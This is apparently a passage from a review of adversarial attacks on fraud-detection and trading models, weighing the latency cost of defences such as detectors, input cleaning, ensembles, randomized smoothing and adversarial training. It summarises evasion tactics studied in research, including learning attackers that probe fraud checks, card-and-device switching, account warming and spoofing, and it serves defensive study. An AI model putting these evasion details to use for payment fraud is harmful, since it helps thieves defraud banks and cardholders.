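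The random forest did better against whole attacks than against single transfers. The attacker planned five to 20 transfers per victim, and the random forest flagged at least one of them in 68 to 93 percent of attacks. Carminati and colleagues conclude that a real thief would find the method too risky and that bank data would be hard to obtain. Instant payments weaken the argument about risk, because a bank that catches the third transfer may never recover the first two.

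An attacker who had the detector's training data, or knew how it computed its features, did about as well as one with neither advantage. Only a white-box attacker, who had an exact copy of the detector, evaded it every time. Even that attacker had to give up more than 60 percent of the planned transfers against the random forest, because the copy revealed that the bank would catch them. A good detector therefore limits losses even when the attacker has a copy of it.

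Researchers who study card payments often use a public set of 284,807 purchases that European cardholders made over two days in 2013. Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, altered the frauds in this data and cut the share that a linear model caught from 92 to 56 percent. Of the 36 altered frauds that fooled this model, 34 also fooled a random forest. But the publishers had replaced almost all the original details with 28 anonymous numbers to protect the cardholders. The attack shifted each of these by 2.2, and nobody can tell what purchase, if any, would produce the altered numbers. The experiment shows that the models are sensitive to small changes, but it doesn't show that a thief could make those changes. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, therefore count an altered record as a successful attack only if it is still valid.

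### Attackers who learn from declined payments

Most card thieves have neither a bank's data nor access to the victim's phone, but they do learn whether each payment went through. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) found few studies of attacks on fraud detectors. One of them treated a thief's use of a set of stolen cards as a problem for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that earn a reward.

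In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) built such an attacker and rewarded it for each accepted payment. It sets details such as the amount and may have access to some fixed facts about the card, but not to the card's or the shop's past payments, which the fraud model uses. Unlike the attacker in the bank study, it starts with no data.

The researchers tested the attack on simulated payments against a random forest and a neural network, which had missed similar shares of ordinary fraud (18 and 19 percent). The neural network accepted 80 percent of the attacker's first 300 payments and 97 percent of the first 4,000. The random forest accepted 24 and 28 percent, not much worse than its result on ordinary fraud. Its advantage was smaller on the European card data, where it accepted 64 percent of 4,000 payments in the hardest setting for the attacker, compared with 96 percent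 for the neural network. A company that compares models only on past fraud could easily choose the one that is more vulnerable to an attacker who learns.

The attacker in these tests had some advantages a real thief lacks. In the system the paper describes, a declined payment also blocks the card, so 300 attempts at a 24 percent success rate would leave 228 cards blocked. Each simulated attempt also started afresh, so failures didn't accumulate in the histories used as input to the model. In a real system, a run of declined payments at one shop would raise the risk score of the next one if the counters were up to date.

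Real payment records show people adapting in this way by hand. In *TRIDENT-Seq*, Han and colleagues examined 2,880 payment histories from Ant International, which included known cases of evasion and honest customers whose behaviour looked similar. Their model placed 374 histories close together, most of them evasion cases. After a response such as a rejection, customers in this group nearly always tried the same merchant again, typically within about five minutes. In the other histories, the typical gap was almost 23 hours.

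In one of these histories, a payer whose first payment failed tried another card. When that failed too, the payer changed both card and device but kept the same IP address, and the third attempt succeeded 120 seconds after the first. The payer had about a minute between attempts, far longer than the model has for each decision. Han and colleagues interpret the sequence as evasion, though an honest customer with a faulty card might do something similar.

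The study also describes a much slower method, account warming. The fraudster makes ordinary-looking payments for some time before misusing the account, so that the fraud is harder to distinguish from the account's history. To detect this, the company needs a longer payment history or evidence from outside the account, rather than a faster model.

### Inputs that make a model slow

An attacker can also try to delay the model's answer without changing it. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, call this a latency attack. Traditional attacks that slow a service overwhelm it with requests, but a latency attack needs only a few because each makes the model do far more work than usual. It can therefore pass filters that count requests or measure their size, and a firm that monitors only accuracy may not notice it.

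The attack works on models whose workload depends on the input. Some neural networks have early exits, where they stop calculating if they are confident enough of the answer. In *A Panda?*, Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) altered images to keep such networks below the confidence needed to stop at each exit, which removed 90 to 100 percent of the benefit of early exits. In a set-up where a small device handled easy images and sent the rest to a remote server, answers took 1.5 to 5 times as long. A universal perturbation, a single change applied to every image, removed only 5 to 45 percent of the benefit. Ordinary adversarial examples often made the networks faster, because they produced wrong answers with high confidence. Testing only with ordinary adversarial examples would therefore miss this weakness.

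*Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers made Microsoft's online translator take 6,000 times as long to respond. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), a single input raised the translator's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds. Translation models are especially exposed because they produce text piece by piece and their own output determines when they stop. *Energy-Latency Attacks* lists about two dozen published attacks, all on models for images, language or speech and none on trading or fraud models.

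Many financial models are hard to attack in this way. A linear model or a plain neural network does the same arithmetic for every input. Ant International's model reads at most 300 past payments, so a fraudster can't slow it down by building up a longer history. Gu and colleagues recommend this kind of limit, which applies before the slow step begins. Limiting the step's output would save no time, because the model would already have done the work.

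A cascade, in which a fast model passes uncertain cases to a slower check, is more vulnerable. *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026), a study of cascades of language models, points out that an attacker can fool the weak first model or push cases to the later ones, which use more compute. Suppose a payment company handles a million payments a day and sends 50,000 of them to the slower check. An attacker who submits another 50,000, each just suspicious enough to be sent there, increases the total by only 5 percent but doubles the load on that check. Genuine payments sent to the check then wait in the same queue.

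Gu and colleagues stress that whether a slower model causes harm depends on the system around it. Ant's model takes about 47 milliseconds on average. An attack that made it take 1.5 times as long would raise that to 70 milliseconds, still well within its 120-millisecond budget. A fivefold increase would bring it to 233 milliseconds, past the deadline. The attacker's gain would then depend on how the company handles late answers.

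Trading has a cruder version called quote stuffing, in which a trader sends and cancels huge numbers of orders so that rivals have more messages to process. The trader doesn't need to know anything about rivals' models, but the tactic could still work against programs that already fall behind during bursts of messages.

### Attacks in real markets and payment systems

Spoofing is the best-documented way of deceiving trading programs. In 2015 an American jury convicted the futures trader Michael Coscia of spoofing. His software placed large orders and cancelled them within a fraction of a second so that his smaller orders on the other side would trade at better prices. In 2020 JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million over spoofing by its traders in metals and US government bond markets.

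The attacks that Goldblum and colleagues computed look much like spoofing, although nobody programmed them to imitate it. Attacks tailored to a particular minute placed most orders towards the outer edges of the order book, where orders are less likely to trade. The researchers warn that regulators may find such patterns harder to notice than hand-made ones. An intention to cancel could also be harder to prove, because the simulated attacker's orders stayed in the book and some might have traded.

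Attackers have also moved markets with false information, which requires no knowledge of trading models. Nehemya and colleagues mention hackers who spread fake news to influence share prices. In the best-known case, a false report of explosions at the White House appeared on the Associated Press's Twitter account in 2013, and American share prices briefly plunged.

Neither paper on trading models reports a real attack with a computed perturbation. A victim might not recognise such an attack, since losing trades after wrong forecasts are common.

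Thieves do get past fraud checks on payments. Zeng and colleagues cite worldwide card-fraud losses of $33.41 billion in 2024, but that total doesn't show how many thieves had worked out how a model would respond and how many were just lucky. Companies rarely share fraud data or results, for confidentiality, so the lack of published cases is only weak evidence that thieves aren't already using learning programs like Lunghi's.

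## Defences that add work to every decision

A firm rarely knows which inputs an attacker has altered, so a defence that runs at the moment of decision has to examine every input. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) describes two common defences of this kind. Detectors reject inputs that show signs of tampering, while purification tries to undo the tampering. A firm can also take a vote among several models, or among one model's outputs on many noisy copies of the input.

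Nobody appears to have published timings of these defences on a trading or payment model, so it is hard to say how much time they would take in finance. Most of the available timings come from work on images, text and malware, and they apply only partly to finance.

### Adding up the time

If a defence and a model run one after the other, their times add up. If they run side by side on separate processors, the slowest one sets the time:

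in sequence: T = T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ

in parallel: T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ) + C

Here C is the time needed to hand out the input and combine the answers. For example, *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* (2026) gives times for three kinds of fraud model. A set of decision trees takes 0.6 milliseconds, an LSTM 4.2, and a network that examines links between accounts 28.4. All three take 33.2 milliseconds in sequence and at least 28.4 in parallel, so extra processors help little when one model is much slower than the rest. The trees and the LSTM take 4.8 milliseconds in sequence, which is within the framework's 10-millisecond limit for card payments in shops, although the framework reserves this pair for batch work such as overnight scoring.

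Researchers often report the slowdown from a defence as a ratio, but a firm with a deadline needs to know the added time in milliseconds. *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025), a study of a privacy defence, divides the average time with the defence by the average time without it. A ratio of 1.3 means that answers take 30 percent longer, which adds 0.13 milliseconds for a model that takes 0.42 milliseconds and 14 milliseconds for one that takes 46.66.

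Small overheads are also hard to measure. When Abolfadl repeated the timing of the money-laundering system on the same machine, the p99 latency varied between 3.6 and 8.0 milliseconds, depending on what else the machine was doing. This variation is larger than the delay added by a one-millisecond detector, so one test before adding the detector and one after could easily show latency falling.

### Detectors

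Many fraud models are ensembles of decision trees. *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2022) timed five detectors for such models. In each tree, a series of tests leads the input to an end point, called a leaf. The combination of leaves, one per tree, determines the prediction. Devos and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples reach combinations that ordinary inputs never do.

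Their own detector compares the new input's list with the lists of correctly classified training examples that have the same predicted label. It counts how many leaves differ in each comparison and uses the smallest count as the score. If a model has 50 trees and the most similar training example shares 45 leaves with the input, the score is 5. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the model returns no prediction.

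On eight standard datasets, none of them financial, the detector took between 0.002 and 0.97 milliseconds per input. The time grows with the number of trees and stored examples, but the detector worked almost as well with far fewer examples. The slowest of the five methods, a general one for finding outliers, took up to 7.23 milliseconds. A payment company with a time limit like Ant International's could use any of them.

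The simplest detector checks only the model's uncertainty, and this check took 0.016 to 0.042 milliseconds. It works well against an attacker who makes the smallest change that flips the model's answer. When the attacker made larger changes, the model often gave wrong answers with high confidence, and on one dataset the detector then rated adversarial examples as less suspicious than normal ones. A fraudster who can choose the shop and the amount has no reason to stop at the smallest change. Devos and colleagues' own detector held up better, but they didn't test it against an attacker who knew about it.

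For neural networks, *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) proposes a detector that keeps copies of the network from successive training rounds. The detector runs each input through all the copies and records how far their answers are from the final network's. These differences form a different pattern for an adversarial example than for an ordinary input. On small images, the network took 0.47 milliseconds and analysing the pattern added about 0.13, or 28 percent. That figure assumes the copies run in parallel with the network. Running ten copies in sequence would add another 4.7 milliseconds, so the whole decision would take more than ten times as long as the network alone.

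The same study tested the detector on an LSTM that forecasts temperatures, a task closer to forecasting prices than processing images is. When set to reject 1 percent of normal inputs, the detector caught 95 to 96 percent of altered ones, although the dataset had only 100 test samples. For a company handling a million payments a day, 1,000 of them fraudulent, that 1 percent would mean flagging about 10,000 genuine payments. Even if every fraud were an adversarial example and the detector caught 96 percent of them, more than nine in ten flagged payments would be genuine. The people making those genuine payments would have to wait for a further check, and the detector's measured running time doesn't include that delay.

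### Cleaning the input

The simplest cleaning methods round numbers to fewer digits, average neighbouring values or add random noise. *PuriDefense* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) rates these methods as needing little computation, and diffusion models, which can rebuild a whole image from a noisy version, as needing a lot.

*Don't Lag, RAG* (2025) reports how long it took to clean photographs to which an attacker had added a small, conspicuous patch. Compressing the image took 0.92 seconds, and the classifier was then right 49 percent of the time. A diffusion-based method took 7.98 seconds and raised accuracy to 71 percent. A payment record contains far fewer numbers than a photograph, and a computer can round all of them in much less than a millisecond, so time limits don't prevent simple cleaning, at least in payments.

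But simple input cleaning can make an attack easier. Guo and colleagues tested attackers who submit one altered image after another and learn from the answers, much as a thief tries stolen cards. An undefended classifier was still right on 26.6 percent of images after 200 attempts by the strongest of these attacks, compared with only 5.7 percent for a classifier that averaged neighbouring pixels first. The researchers explain that a fixed cleaning step becomes part of the system the attacker is probing, and that reducing the differences between inputs can speed up the attacker's search.

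Using randomness worked better. PuriDefense divides an image into patches and cleans each one with a model picked at random from a pool. After the same 200 attempts, the classifier was right on 77.3 percent of images. Each patch goes through only one model, so the time stayed about the same whether the pool held one model or ten. An earlier design that ran the whole image through every model slowed down almost in proportion to the number of models.

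On ordinary images, the classifier's accuracy fell from 94.8 percent to 84.1 percent with PuriDefense and to 76.4 percent with pixel averaging. A trading model is only slightly more accurate than random guessing, so such a loss would matter more than the delay. Rounding has a similar drawback. Rounding coarsely enough to remove a 4-cent manipulation of a $141 share would also remove the market's own 4-cent moves, which the model needs for its forecast.

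### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the answers of several models, in the hope that an attack on one won't fool the rest. In *ATHENA*, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) built ensembles of up to 72 image classifiers. Each classifier learned from images transformed in a different way, for example by rotating or compressing them, and the ensemble took a vote or averaged the outputs.

An ensemble whose members each transform the input before classifying it can run them in parallel. It then takes as long as its slowest member, but its memory use grows with the number of members. On one of the two datasets, the slowest transformation took longer than an undefended classifier took to answer, so the ensemble would need more than twice as long as that classifier. In a trading system that decides in a few microseconds, even sending the input to several processors and collecting the answers could take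 too long.

The ensembles also made attacks slower to prepare. An attacker who knew all 22 models in one ensemble needed 34 seconds to compute a strong adversarial example, 170 times as long as for an undefended model. About 72 percent of these examples fooled the ensemble, although they were heavily distorted. The delay matters little to an attacker who can prepare overnight.

An ensemble helps only if its members have different weaknesses. The same perturbation fooled all three of Nehemya's trading networks, and most of the altered frauds that fooled Fok and colleagues' linear model also fooled their random forest. A firm that combined such models would do more computing for little extra protection. Zeng and colleagues have tested ensembles on fraud data, but a firm would still have to measure how long one takes on its own system.

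### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing makes many copies of the input, say 100, adds different random noise to each, runs the same model on all of them and returns the most common answer. An attacker must then change enough of these answers to make a different one the most common. If the majority is large enough, one can prove that no change to the input below a certain size would alter the result, except with a small, known probability of error. Fenaux and colleagues note that defences with such guarantees are often impractical because they need so much computing.

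The model that Han and colleagues describe takes 46.66 milliseconds on average. In sequence, 100 passes would take

100 × 46.66 = 4,666 milliseconds,

or about 4.7 seconds. That is 39 times the 120 milliseconds that Ant International allows for the model. A small tree model that takes 0.42 milliseconds, like the one in Abolfadl's system, could do 100 passes in 42 milliseconds and stay within the same limit. Some models are faster still. *Fraud is Not Just Rarity* (2025) reports an average of 0.0038 milliseconds per payment for a random forest on card data, so 100 passes would take about 0.4 milliseconds. (The figure is an average over a whole test set, and a single payment may take longer.)

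With 100 separate processors, Ant could run all the copies at once, but waiting for every result would take as long as the slowest copy. If delays are independent, at least one copy would exceed the model's p99 latency of 80.16 milliseconds for 63 percent of payments. The program could stop after 51 matching votes, which are enough to settle a choice between two answers, but stopping early would weaken the guarantee because its strength depends on the size of the majority.

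A cheaper option is batching, in which one processor handles several copies together. With n copies in batches of b, the time is

T = ⌈n / b⌉ × T(b),

where T(b) is the time for one batch and the brackets mean rounding up. Graphics processors (GPUs) do many calculations at once, so a batch of 20 can take much less than 20 times as long as a single copy. All the copies of a payment exist as soon as it arrives, so the system doesn't have to wait to fill the batch, as it might if it grouped different customers' payments.

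In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) measured how much this helps. They timed three neural networks that classify programs as harmful or harmless, on an ordinary processor (CPU) and on a GPU. The table shows the time per program in milliseconds.

| Network | Processor | No smoothing | 20 copies | 100 copies |
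|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | CPU | 13 | 288 | 1,554 |
| MalConv | GPU | 21 | 29 | 156 |
| MalConvGCT | CPU | 58 | 1,404 | 7,918 |
| MalConvGCT | GPU | 9 | 40 | 315 |
| AvastConv | CPU | 54 | 1,408 | 7,329 |
| AvastConv | GPU | 12 | 31 | 231 |

On the CPU, 20 copies took 22 to 26 times as long as one undefended run. On the GPU, 20 copies took 1.3 to 4.3 times as long, and 100 copies took 7 to 34 times as long. If the same ratios applied to Ant's model, which already runs on a GPU, 20 copies would take between 63 and 203 milliseconds and might or might not fit the budget. A hundred would take at least 340 milliseconds. The extra copies would also occupy hardware that other payments need, so waiting times could rise during busy periods even if a test with one payment met the budget.

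The malware study also shows that the kind of noise can matter as much as the number of copies. One attack pads a harmful program with pieces of harmless ones. Without a defence, MalConv caught 26 percent of the altered programs. With 20 copies in which random bytes were blanked, it caught 24 percent, so the extra work did not help. With 20 copies in which random bytes were removed instead, it caught 92 percent in about the same time.

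Nobody seems to know which kind of noise would work for trading and payments. A program can add noise to an amount but not to the name of a shop. In the experiment by Nehemya and colleagues, roughly one forecast in six flipped under random price changes as small as the attacker's. A single noisy run would therefore be unreliable, and a stable vote might require running the model on many noisy copies of the input.

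Gibert and colleagues propose a faster vote, which cuts the program under test into pieces and gives each piece one vote. An attacker who overwrites p consecutive bytes can affect at most ⌈p / z⌉ + 1 pieces of z bytes each. Every flipped vote reduces the majority's lead by two, so the result is safe if the lead is at least twice the number of affected pieces. For example, if 70 of 100 pieces look harmful, the attacker has to control more than 20 of them to change the result. On the CPU this took four to 12 times as long as an undefended run, much less time than classifying 20 noisy copies. A payment company could divide a customer's history in the same way, but if a theft showed only in the last few payments, the pieces covering months of honest payments would outvote it.

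*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares the running times of smoothing and other defences on a language model that judges whether film reviews are positive. The undefended model took 75 seconds to process the whole test set, as did two adversarially trained models, whose extra work takes place before use. Two smoothing methods took 1,752 and 1,772 seconds, more than 23 times as long.

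Hoang and colleagues' own defence, AdvFooler, needed 77 seconds, or 2.6 percent more. It runs the model only once and adds a little random noise to its internal calculations, so an attacker who tries many small changes gets inconsistent feedback. Under one common attack, the model's accuracy was 12 percent without a defence, 49 percent with AdvFooler and 51 percent with the better smoothing method.

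The same 2.6 percent increase would slow Ant's model by about 1.2 milliseconds. Whether AdvFooler would protect a fraud model is less certain. An attacker can average out the noise by submitting the same input repeatedly, an attack Hoang and colleagues didn't test. This might be harder for a thief, since a declined payment can block the card. The noise would also make some borderline decisions depend on chance, so the company might decline an honest customer's payment and accept the same one a minute later.

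### Would a detector make a fast trading system useless?

Nehemya and colleagues trained two detectors to recognise their altered price data. One compares each new sample with the most similar known ones, and the other is a neural network. The researchers gave the defender advantages that no real trader would have, including the exact perturbation and the share of samples that contained it (10 percent). The first detector still failed to find the altered data. The neural network found more of it but raised many false alarms. Both got worse over the following weeks, so a trader would have to retrain them regularly. Nehemya and colleagues suggest that detection requires modelling normal market behaviour, which is about as hard as predicting the market.

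Nehemya and colleagues also argue that a complex detector's computing time could make a trading system "irrelevant in HFT" (high-frequency trading). They didn't measure that time, and their own models used one-minute prices to predict five minutes ahead. The slowest detector that Devos and colleagues tested would take up about 0.002 percent of those five minutes. Computing time is negligible for the kind of system that Nehemya and colleagues attacked, and the bigger problem is that their detectors didn't work.

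The argument is stronger for firms that race for orders. Even a simple check of a model's uncertainty took 16 to 42 microseconds in Devos and colleagues' tests, longer than the usual winning margin in London and enough to lose many races. Their own detector needed only about 2 microseconds on the two smallest datasets, so a firm using it would lose some races but far from all. However, these times are averages over thousands of inputs, and a detector that needed more stored examples to cover varied market conditions would be slower.

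Some traders evidently accept the extra work of simple checks, since Nehemya and colleagues mention systems that filter out abnormal price changes while preparing the data. Such a filter catches large errors but would miss a change of 0.02 percent, which the attacker keeps small to get past it.

### Comparing several brokers' prices

As a second defence, Nehemya and colleagues suggest comparing several brokers' prices and discarding any that don't match. The comparison takes almost no time, but the trader has to wait for the slowest feed. If the second feed arrived 50 milliseconds after the first, a firm racing others to the same trade would lose every time.

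For slower traders, the harder problem is deciding what counts as a mismatch. Two untampered feeds can disagree because of technical faults or because the brokers record prices at slightly different moments. A tolerance of 5 cents will miss a 4-cent manipulation, but a tolerance of 1 cent may throw away good data whenever the market moves quickly. The trader also can't tell which of two feeds is wrong. Adding a third lets the trader use the middle price, which a single dishonest broker can never push outside the range of the other two.

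Comparing feeds protects only against someone who alters the data on its way from the exchange. It doesn't help against fake orders like those in Goldblum and colleagues' experiments, because those orders are in the order book and every honest broker reports them. Nehemya and colleagues expect some traders to accept the risk of an attack rather than pay for several feeds. They point out that regulators don't face the time limits traders do and can compare many brokers' records afterwards, using detectors too slow for a trader.

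## Building robustness in before the model is used

A company that has no time to check every input can instead change the model before using it. The usual method is adversarial training, in which the model learns from altered inputs paired with their correct labels. The trained model does the same calculations for each decision as an ordinary model of the same size, so it is just as fast, as Hoang and colleagues' timings showed.

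### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model's settings to make its average error on past examples as small as possible. Adversarial training also simulates an attacker who makes each example as hard as possible:

min over θ of the average of { max over x′ in A(x) of L(f(x′; θ), y) }

Here x is a record and y is its correct label. A(x) is the set of altered records an attacker could make from x, and θ stands for the model's settings. The loss L grows as the model's answer f gets further from y.

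Suppose a thief can send a fraudulent payment unchanged, with a new email address, or with a new email address and a different device. The model's loss is 0.2 for the unchanged payment, 0.5 with the new address and 1.4 with both changes. Adversarial training adjusts the model to reduce the largest loss, 1.4, where ordinary training would use only the unchanged payment. After each adjustment it searches again for the version with the largest loss, because that may now be a different one.

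This search adds a lot of computing to training. For neural networks, engineers often use projected gradient descent (PGD), which calculates the small change to the input that would raise the loss fastest, makes that change, and repeats. Each repetition needs about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so training with a ten-step search needs roughly 11 times as much computing as ordinary training. *DeepTrust* (2025), a study of Android malware detection, adapts a faster version of the method for this reason.

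Payment records are harder to search for adversarial examples because many fields contain categories, such as card brand, which can't change by a small amount. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, found that searching valid records takes thousands of model runs and can take seconds per example. At five seconds each, altering 100,000 records once would take almost six days. To use PGD during training, they therefore allow impossible in-between values, such as a card that is partly Visa and partly Mastercard. They then test the finished model with the slow search through valid records.

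### FraudBench: attacks that obey the rules

Zeng and colleagues built FraudBench to measure how such defences perform on financial data. It covers four public datasets: the European card purchases that Fok and colleagues altered, 590,540 online payments (IEEE-CIS), about 1.3 million simulated card payments (Sparkov), and about 1.3 million loans from the American company Lending Club. For the loans, the model predicts default instead of fraud. A fifth of the loans defaulted, while 0.17 to 3.5 percent of the payments were fraudulent, depending on the dataset.

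The main tests use a small neural network and an attacker who knows it completely. The researchers ran the attack in three ways: ignoring the rules that a valid record must obey, ignoring them but discarding invalid records afterwards, and repairing the record after every step. A stricter version of the third method also barred the attacker from changing fields that a borrower or payer doesn't control, such as credit-bureau records.

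The loan data show why the timing of the repair matters. A loan of $10,000 over 36 months at 1 percent a month has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If an attack lowers the loan to $9,500 but not the instalment, a simple check would reject the record. An attacker who knows the formula also lowers the instalment to $315.54, and the record passes the check.

When the researchers threw out invalid records afterwards, an average of only 3.7 altered loans were valid and changed the model's prediction. With repairs during the attack, the number rose to 2,071.0. It rose again, to 2,832.3, when the attacker couldn't touch protected fields, probably because the attack could no longer break rules involving those fields. The model and the permitted size of the changes were the same throughout. A lender that tested its model only by filtering would have concluded that it was almost safe. (The count includes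 every changed prediction, so some of the altered loans may have looked worse to the model, which would not help a borrower.)

On IEEE-CIS, repairs raised the count from 0 to 93.7, but protecting fields cut it to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues explain the contrast by saying that the loan model relies heavily on fields that borrowers fill in, while the payment model relies heavily on fields that payers can't edit.

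The low count on IEEE-CIS also reflects a limit of the test, in which the card brand never changes, though a real fraudster can use a different brand of card. The program stores each brand as a 1 or a 0, and the attack can change these numbers by at most 0.1, so the repair always restores the original brand.

The table shows how well the defences worked against the repairing attack with protected fields. The attack on the European card data was unrestricted because those data are anonymised and have no such rules. The scores are PR-AUC, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a model ranks frauds or defaults above other records. A random ranking scores about the share of frauds or defaults in the data, which is 0.20 for the loans.

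| Data | No attack, no defence | Attack, no defence | Attack, adversarial training | Attack, clipping | Attack, three-model ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |
| European cards | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |

Adversarial training clearly helped on the loan data. The gain on IEEE-CIS was only slightly larger than the variation between runs, and the European results varied too much to rank the defences.

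Clipping moves any value more than three standard deviations from the average back to that limit. It takes almost no time, but it didn't help on any of the datasets. The attack moved each numeric field by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, so few altered values would have crossed the limit. The ensemble, which averages the neural network with a linear model and a set of decision trees, did well only on the European data.

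The loan result may make adversarial training look better than it is. The trained model scored slightly higher under attack than the undefended model did without one, so it may have learned to recognise the attack. Zeng and colleagues don't give the trained models' scores without an attack, which would show how much the defence lowers performance when nobody is attacking. They also trained and tested with the same attack. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports that this attack cut another model's accuracy on Lending Club data from 59.7 to 22.4 percent, and that a stronger one cut it to 9.0 percent.

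### Why retraining failed on price data

Nehemya and colleagues had much less success with their trading models. They added their 0.02 percent price changes to part of the training data, kept the correct labels and retrained. As the share of altered data grew, the models became harder to fool but worse at forecasting. When 40 percent of the data was altered, the models still predicted a rise for about 70 percent of the attacked samples, down from more than 90 percent. Their accuracy on unaltered data fell from almost 70 percent to a little under 60 percent. The researchers concluded that the method doesn't suit trading, even though they had trained on the exact perturbation used in the attack.

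The price rose in half of the test samples, so an accurate model would predict a rise about half of the time without any attack. Retraining roughly halved the attack's effect, from more than 40 percentage points above that level to about 20. But it also roughly halved the models' advantage over a coin toss, and a trader would bear that loss every day, whether or not anyone attacked.

The results probably differ from FraudBench's partly because a price model has little besides prices to rely on. Nehemya and colleagues' models used 17 numbers, 15 from recent prices and two from the time of day. An attacker who controls the price feed controls those 15, and a model that learns to ignore tiny price changes also loses real information. A loan model can instead give more weight to credit-bureau records. The order-book models that Goldblum and colleagues attacked barely beat random guessing, so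 they could tolerate even less loss of information.

Nehemya and colleagues also reported the loss of accuracy on untouched data. FraudBench does not, so adversarial training may have caused a similar loss there that went unreported. Nehemya and colleagues retrained finished models on one fixed pattern, while FraudBench used attacks tailored to each record. Neither study tested its method on the other's kind of data, so it is hard to say how much each difference matters.

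### Inputs an attacker cannot edit

A company can also remove the inputs that an attacker could change. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso measured how much this lowers accuracy, on data where guessing would be right half the time. On IEEE-CIS, they assumed that a fraudster could change the card type, the email domain and the device type. Without these three fields, accuracy fell from 75.5 to 68.5 percent. On a set of home-loan applications, where applicants could change 28 of the 33 fields, it fell from 68.0 to 55.6 percent. On a set of Twitter accounts, some run by bots, accuracy hardly changed.

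Kireev and colleagues use these stripped-down models as a minimum standard. An attacker can't fool them by editing the removed fields, so an adversarially trained model is worth using only if it is more accurate than they are. On the IEEE-CIS dataset, a model trained against attackers with $30 to spend on each payment was no more accurate than the stripped-down model.

The inputs that are hardest to fake, such as an account's history, may also be the slowest to fetch. Relying on them more can delay the decision even if the model runs no slower. Attackers can fake even these inputs through account warming.

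In trading, anyone can add orders to the order book, but some orders are riskier to fake because they are more likely to trade. A firm could train its model to give less weight to the outer price levels, where Goldblum and colleagues placed most of the orders in their tailored attacks. This would add no time to a decision, but the firm would first have to measure how much genuine information those levels contain.

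### Making the attacker pay

A company can estimate what each change to a field would cost a fraudster and train the model against every combination of changes within a given budget, rather than trust the field completely or remove it. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2023) gives prices for the IEEE-CIS fields. A Yahoo email address cost $0.12, while an address from the internet provider EarthLink would cost about $50 because the buyer needs a subscription. A false device type was priced at $0.10 and a stolen Visa or Mastercard at $20. A fraudster with $10 can therefore change the device type and buy a Yahoo address but can't afford another card, so the model can still learn from the card type.

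The budget can also depend on what the fraudster stands to gain. If g(x) is the gain from a fraudulent payment and τ is the smallest profit worth the effort, the fraudster will spend at most

ε(x) = g(x) − τ.

With a minimum profit of $50, the limit is $1,950 for a $2,000 payment and $150 for a $200 payment. Training with this limit gives the most protection to the payments where a mistake costs the most.

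Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso tested training with a fixed attack budget and with one based on the attacker's profit. Without a defence, they could disguise nearly all the frauds that one neural network had caught on IEEE-CIS, for an average profit of $125 each. Training with a fixed budget worked against attackers who spent no more than that amount, but attackers with much more money still made large profits. On the home-loan data, it sometimes increased the profit of an attacker who spent more on larger loans. The researchers therefore recommend the profit-based budget when a company doesn't know how its attackers decide what to spend.

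### Robust decision trees

Many fraud models consist of decision trees, and PGD doesn't work on them. A tree's output can stay the same as a payment rises from $400 to $499, then jump at $500, so the search has no slope to follow. An exact search is possible, but *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that it can take up to an hour to find a single adversarial example.

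One method accounts for attacks while a decision tree is being trained. The tree is built from rules such as "amount below $500". For each possible rule, the method calculates which training examples an attacker could afford to push across the threshold and assumes that they end up on the side that does the most damage. It then picks the rule that best separates the classes under that assumption. The permitted changes can differ by field and by direction, because some values are easier to raise than to lower. In a test on spam links posted on Twitter, the best model made evasion 10.6 times as expensive. Assuming a stronger attacker generally lowered accuracy and caused more false alarms, and it didn't always make the model more robust.

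*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos, 2025) compared several such methods on a sample of IEEE-CIS. An ordinary random forest classified 77 percent of payments correctly, but only 10 percent under attack. A forest grown with a robust method called Groot scored 77 percent without an attack and 76 percent under one. It took 2.51 seconds to train, compared with 0.32 seconds for the ordinary forest. Another method, Robust Boost, scored 78 percent with and without an attack but took 2,823 seconds (about 47 minutes) to train.

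These results come from a solver that checks every permitted change, so they don't depend on the strength of a particular attack. However, the test allowed only tiny changes, and it allowed them in every field, including those a fraudster can't edit. The solver typically took ten to 100 times as long to check a Groot forest as the forest took to train, but training and checking both happen before the model is used, so they don't delay payments.

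To protect ordinary trees, Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues first train a neural network to represent each category as a list of numbers, so that categories an attacker can easily swap end up close together. They then merge the closest categories into groups and train the trees on the groups. If two email domains are in the same group, the trees treat them identically, so switching between them doesn't change the output. The only extra step at decision time is looking up each category's group.

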